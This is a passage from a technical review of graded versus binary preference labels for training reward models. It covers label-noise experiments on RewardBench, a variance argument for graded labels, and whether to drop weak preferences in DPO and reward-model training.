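| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

Moving every label by one level, except where that would take it past the end of the scale, left the score essentially unchanged. Replacing labels at random was far more harmful. A random replacement can turn a preference for A into a preference for B, which a one-level shift can't do because 0 lies between 1 and −1.

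On RewardBench, then, the direction of a preference mattered much more than its exact grade. This is partly expected, because the benchmark checks only which of two responses scores higher. Accurate grades might still help a reward model get the size of score differences right, which can matter in reinforcement learning.

The result also doesn't show that grades are useless. After the shift, a 3 stays a 3 or becomes a 2, and a 1 becomes a 0 or a 2. Strong preferences still have higher labels on average, and a model trained on thousands of pairs can average out much of the noise. Including a binary model in the same table would have shown how much the remaining information helped.

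Afsharrad and colleagues call this systematic noise and say that the learned thresholds absorb it. But their test moved each label in a random direction, so it doesn't represent a rater who consistently grades too strongly. Thresholds could absorb a shift shared by all raters, but not the difference between a rater who grades strongly and one who grades mildly, which is the more likely problem in a dataset with several vendors.

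The scores also rise from 80.8 to 84.6 as the share of moved labels increases from 75% to 100%. The added noise is unlikely to have helped, so this is another sign that single runs can differ by several points, as much as most of the differences between methods.

The result is mildly reassuring for scale designers, because if an error of one level does little harm, it can't matter much whether raters agree on the boundary between "better" and "much better".

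### Why graded labels could reduce the data needed

Liu and colleagues give a mathematical argument for collecting grades. They represent each rater's answer as a number z between 0 and 1. On a scale with five outcomes, z could be 1 if A is better, 0.75 if A is slightly better, 0.5 if the two are the same, 0.25 if B is slightly better, and 0 if B is better. The loss is the soft-label formula with z in place of p.

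The argument depends on one assumption, that for any pair of responses the average of z over all raters equals the share of the population that prefers A. If that share is 80%, the average must be 0.8 on every scale. With two buttons, 80% of answers are 1 and 20% are 0. With a tie option, 60% could be 1 and 40% could be 0.5. With five outcomes, 20% could be 1 and 80% could be 0.75.

The averages are equal, but individual answers are closer to 0.8 on the longer scales. The variance, which is the average squared distance from 0.8, is 0.16 with two outcomes, 0.06 with three and 0.01 with five. One answer on the five-outcome scale would then be as precise as the average of 16 binary answers.

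Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this idea. A binary label is equivalent to a graded label with added noise, because flipping a coin that lands on A 75% of the time turns a grade of 0.75 into a binary label. They prove that removing this noise can't increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit random labels. Lower complexity means a tighter limit on how much worse a model can do on new pairs than on its training pairs. With unlimited data, binary and graded labels would lead to the same reward model, so the advantage of graded labels is that they require fewer comparisons.

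The theorem doesn't establish how many fewer, and the factor of 16 is an ideal case that depends on raters who know what the whole population thinks, whereas real raters report how they feel. For the rater in the first section's five-outcome example, binary answers would average 0.73, but graded answers average only 0.69. A reward model trained on her graded answers would learn a difference of 0.78 instead of 1, however much data it had. The graded answers have a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.20 for binary answers, so they reduce the noise, but by far less than in the ideal case.

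Liu and colleagues propose defining "slightly better" as 75% agreement. The assumption would hold if raters could follow this definition, but nobody seems to have tested whether they can.

Liu and colleagues ran experiments that support the mathematics but can't test the assumption about people. They used a strong existing reward model to simulate the population, calculated the share that would prefer each response, and generated labels whose averages were correct by construction. They then trained two small language models on each kind of label, with five runs for each combination of model and label type.

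| Labels | RewardBench accuracy, Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench accuracy, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a third level. Going from three levels to five added less than a point for one model and almost nothing for the other. On new pairs from the training dataset, all four kinds of label gave between 93% and 94% accuracy.

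Liu and colleagues prefer their loss to models with thresholds because it needs no extra parameters, but someone still has to choose a number for every grade. In the experiments, the two middle values were 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0.25 and 0.75. The choice is harmless when a computer generates labels to match it, but with human raters, a wrong value causes an error in the reward model that more data won't remove.

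### Keeping or dropping weak preferences

The simplest way to use grades is to filter the comparisons. Anthropic left out comparisons with its weakest grade, Meta left out those with the two weakest for Llama 3, and the study of chat models' memory kept only those graded "much better". Filtering needs no new loss function and reduces the compute needed for training. Whether it also discards useful information depends on how different the responses are.

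For a rough calculation using the threshold picture, suppose a scale has two strength grades on each side, no tie, and thresholds at −1, 0 and 1. A developer can use all four outcomes, binarise them all, or drop the slight preferences and binarise the rest. For each option, the table gives the number of comparisons the developer would have to collect, including any later dropped, to estimate the score difference as precisely as 100 fully graded comparisons would.

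| True difference | All four outcomes | Binarise everything | Drop slight preferences, then binarise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 130 | 120 |
| 2 | 100 | 192 | 304 |

When the responses are close, dropping the slight preferences loses no information compared with reducing every answer to a binary choice, because strong preferences are a more reliable guide to the better response. When one response is clearly better, nearly every answer favours it, and the occasional "slightly better" is one of the few signs of how large the difference is, so dropping those answers loses a lot of information. Grades are also most useful when one response is clearly better. When the responses are evenly matched, even a perfect report of what the rater felt would give only a third more information than a binary answer.

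The calculation assumes that the developer knows the thresholds and corrects for the filter. Without a correction, filtering exaggerates the differences, though it doesn't change which response scores higher. If the true difference is 0.5, strong preferences for A outnumber strong preferences for B by about two to one, and an ordinary reward model would learn a difference of 0.73. The same distortion occurs under Rao and Kupper's model when a developer discards ties.

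Nvidia's data provide some evidence on a different filter, which excludes pairs whose raters disagreed by more than two points. When Wang and colleagues put those pairs back, the model that had scored 93.7 fell to 92.7. It fell to 92.3 when they also averaged all the raters' answers instead of the closest three. Filtering by agreement therefore made about as much difference as weighting by strength, but it requires several raters per pair, and many datasets have only one.

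More recent evidence comes from *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which studied DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which language models rate each response. The researchers measured the strength of each preference by the gap between the two ratings, which was less than 1 point for about half of the pairs. They divided the dataset into three groups by gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained a copy of Llama 3 8B on each sample. Models trained on pairs with larger gaps did better on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers.

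Pang and colleagues argue for keeping weak preferences but using them differently, although the result above seems to support dropping them. Their method first applies DPO to the pairs with larger gaps. It then trains the model to reproduce only the preferred response from each of the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5, about 12% of the dataset. They report that this beats ordinary DPO and several of its variants on three benchmarks that all use language models as judges.

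The improvement might come from the responses themselves, even if the weak preferences between them were uninformative. The second stage never uses the rejected response, and when two responses have nearly equal ratings, either might be a good example to imitate. The method could work just as well if a coin flip chose the winner of each such pair.

The case against weak preferences in DPO may not apply to reward models either. DPO on two similar responses can make the language model less likely to produce both of them, one reason Pang and colleagues give for handling such pairs separately. A reward model can't fail in that way because it doesn't produce text. It also can't learn by imitating the preferred response, so the nearest equivalent is a loss that sets a small target difference for slight preferences, as soft labels and learned thresholds do. Testing whether the case applies to reward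 models would require training on human grades with and without the weakest ones, using the same loss and several runs of each.
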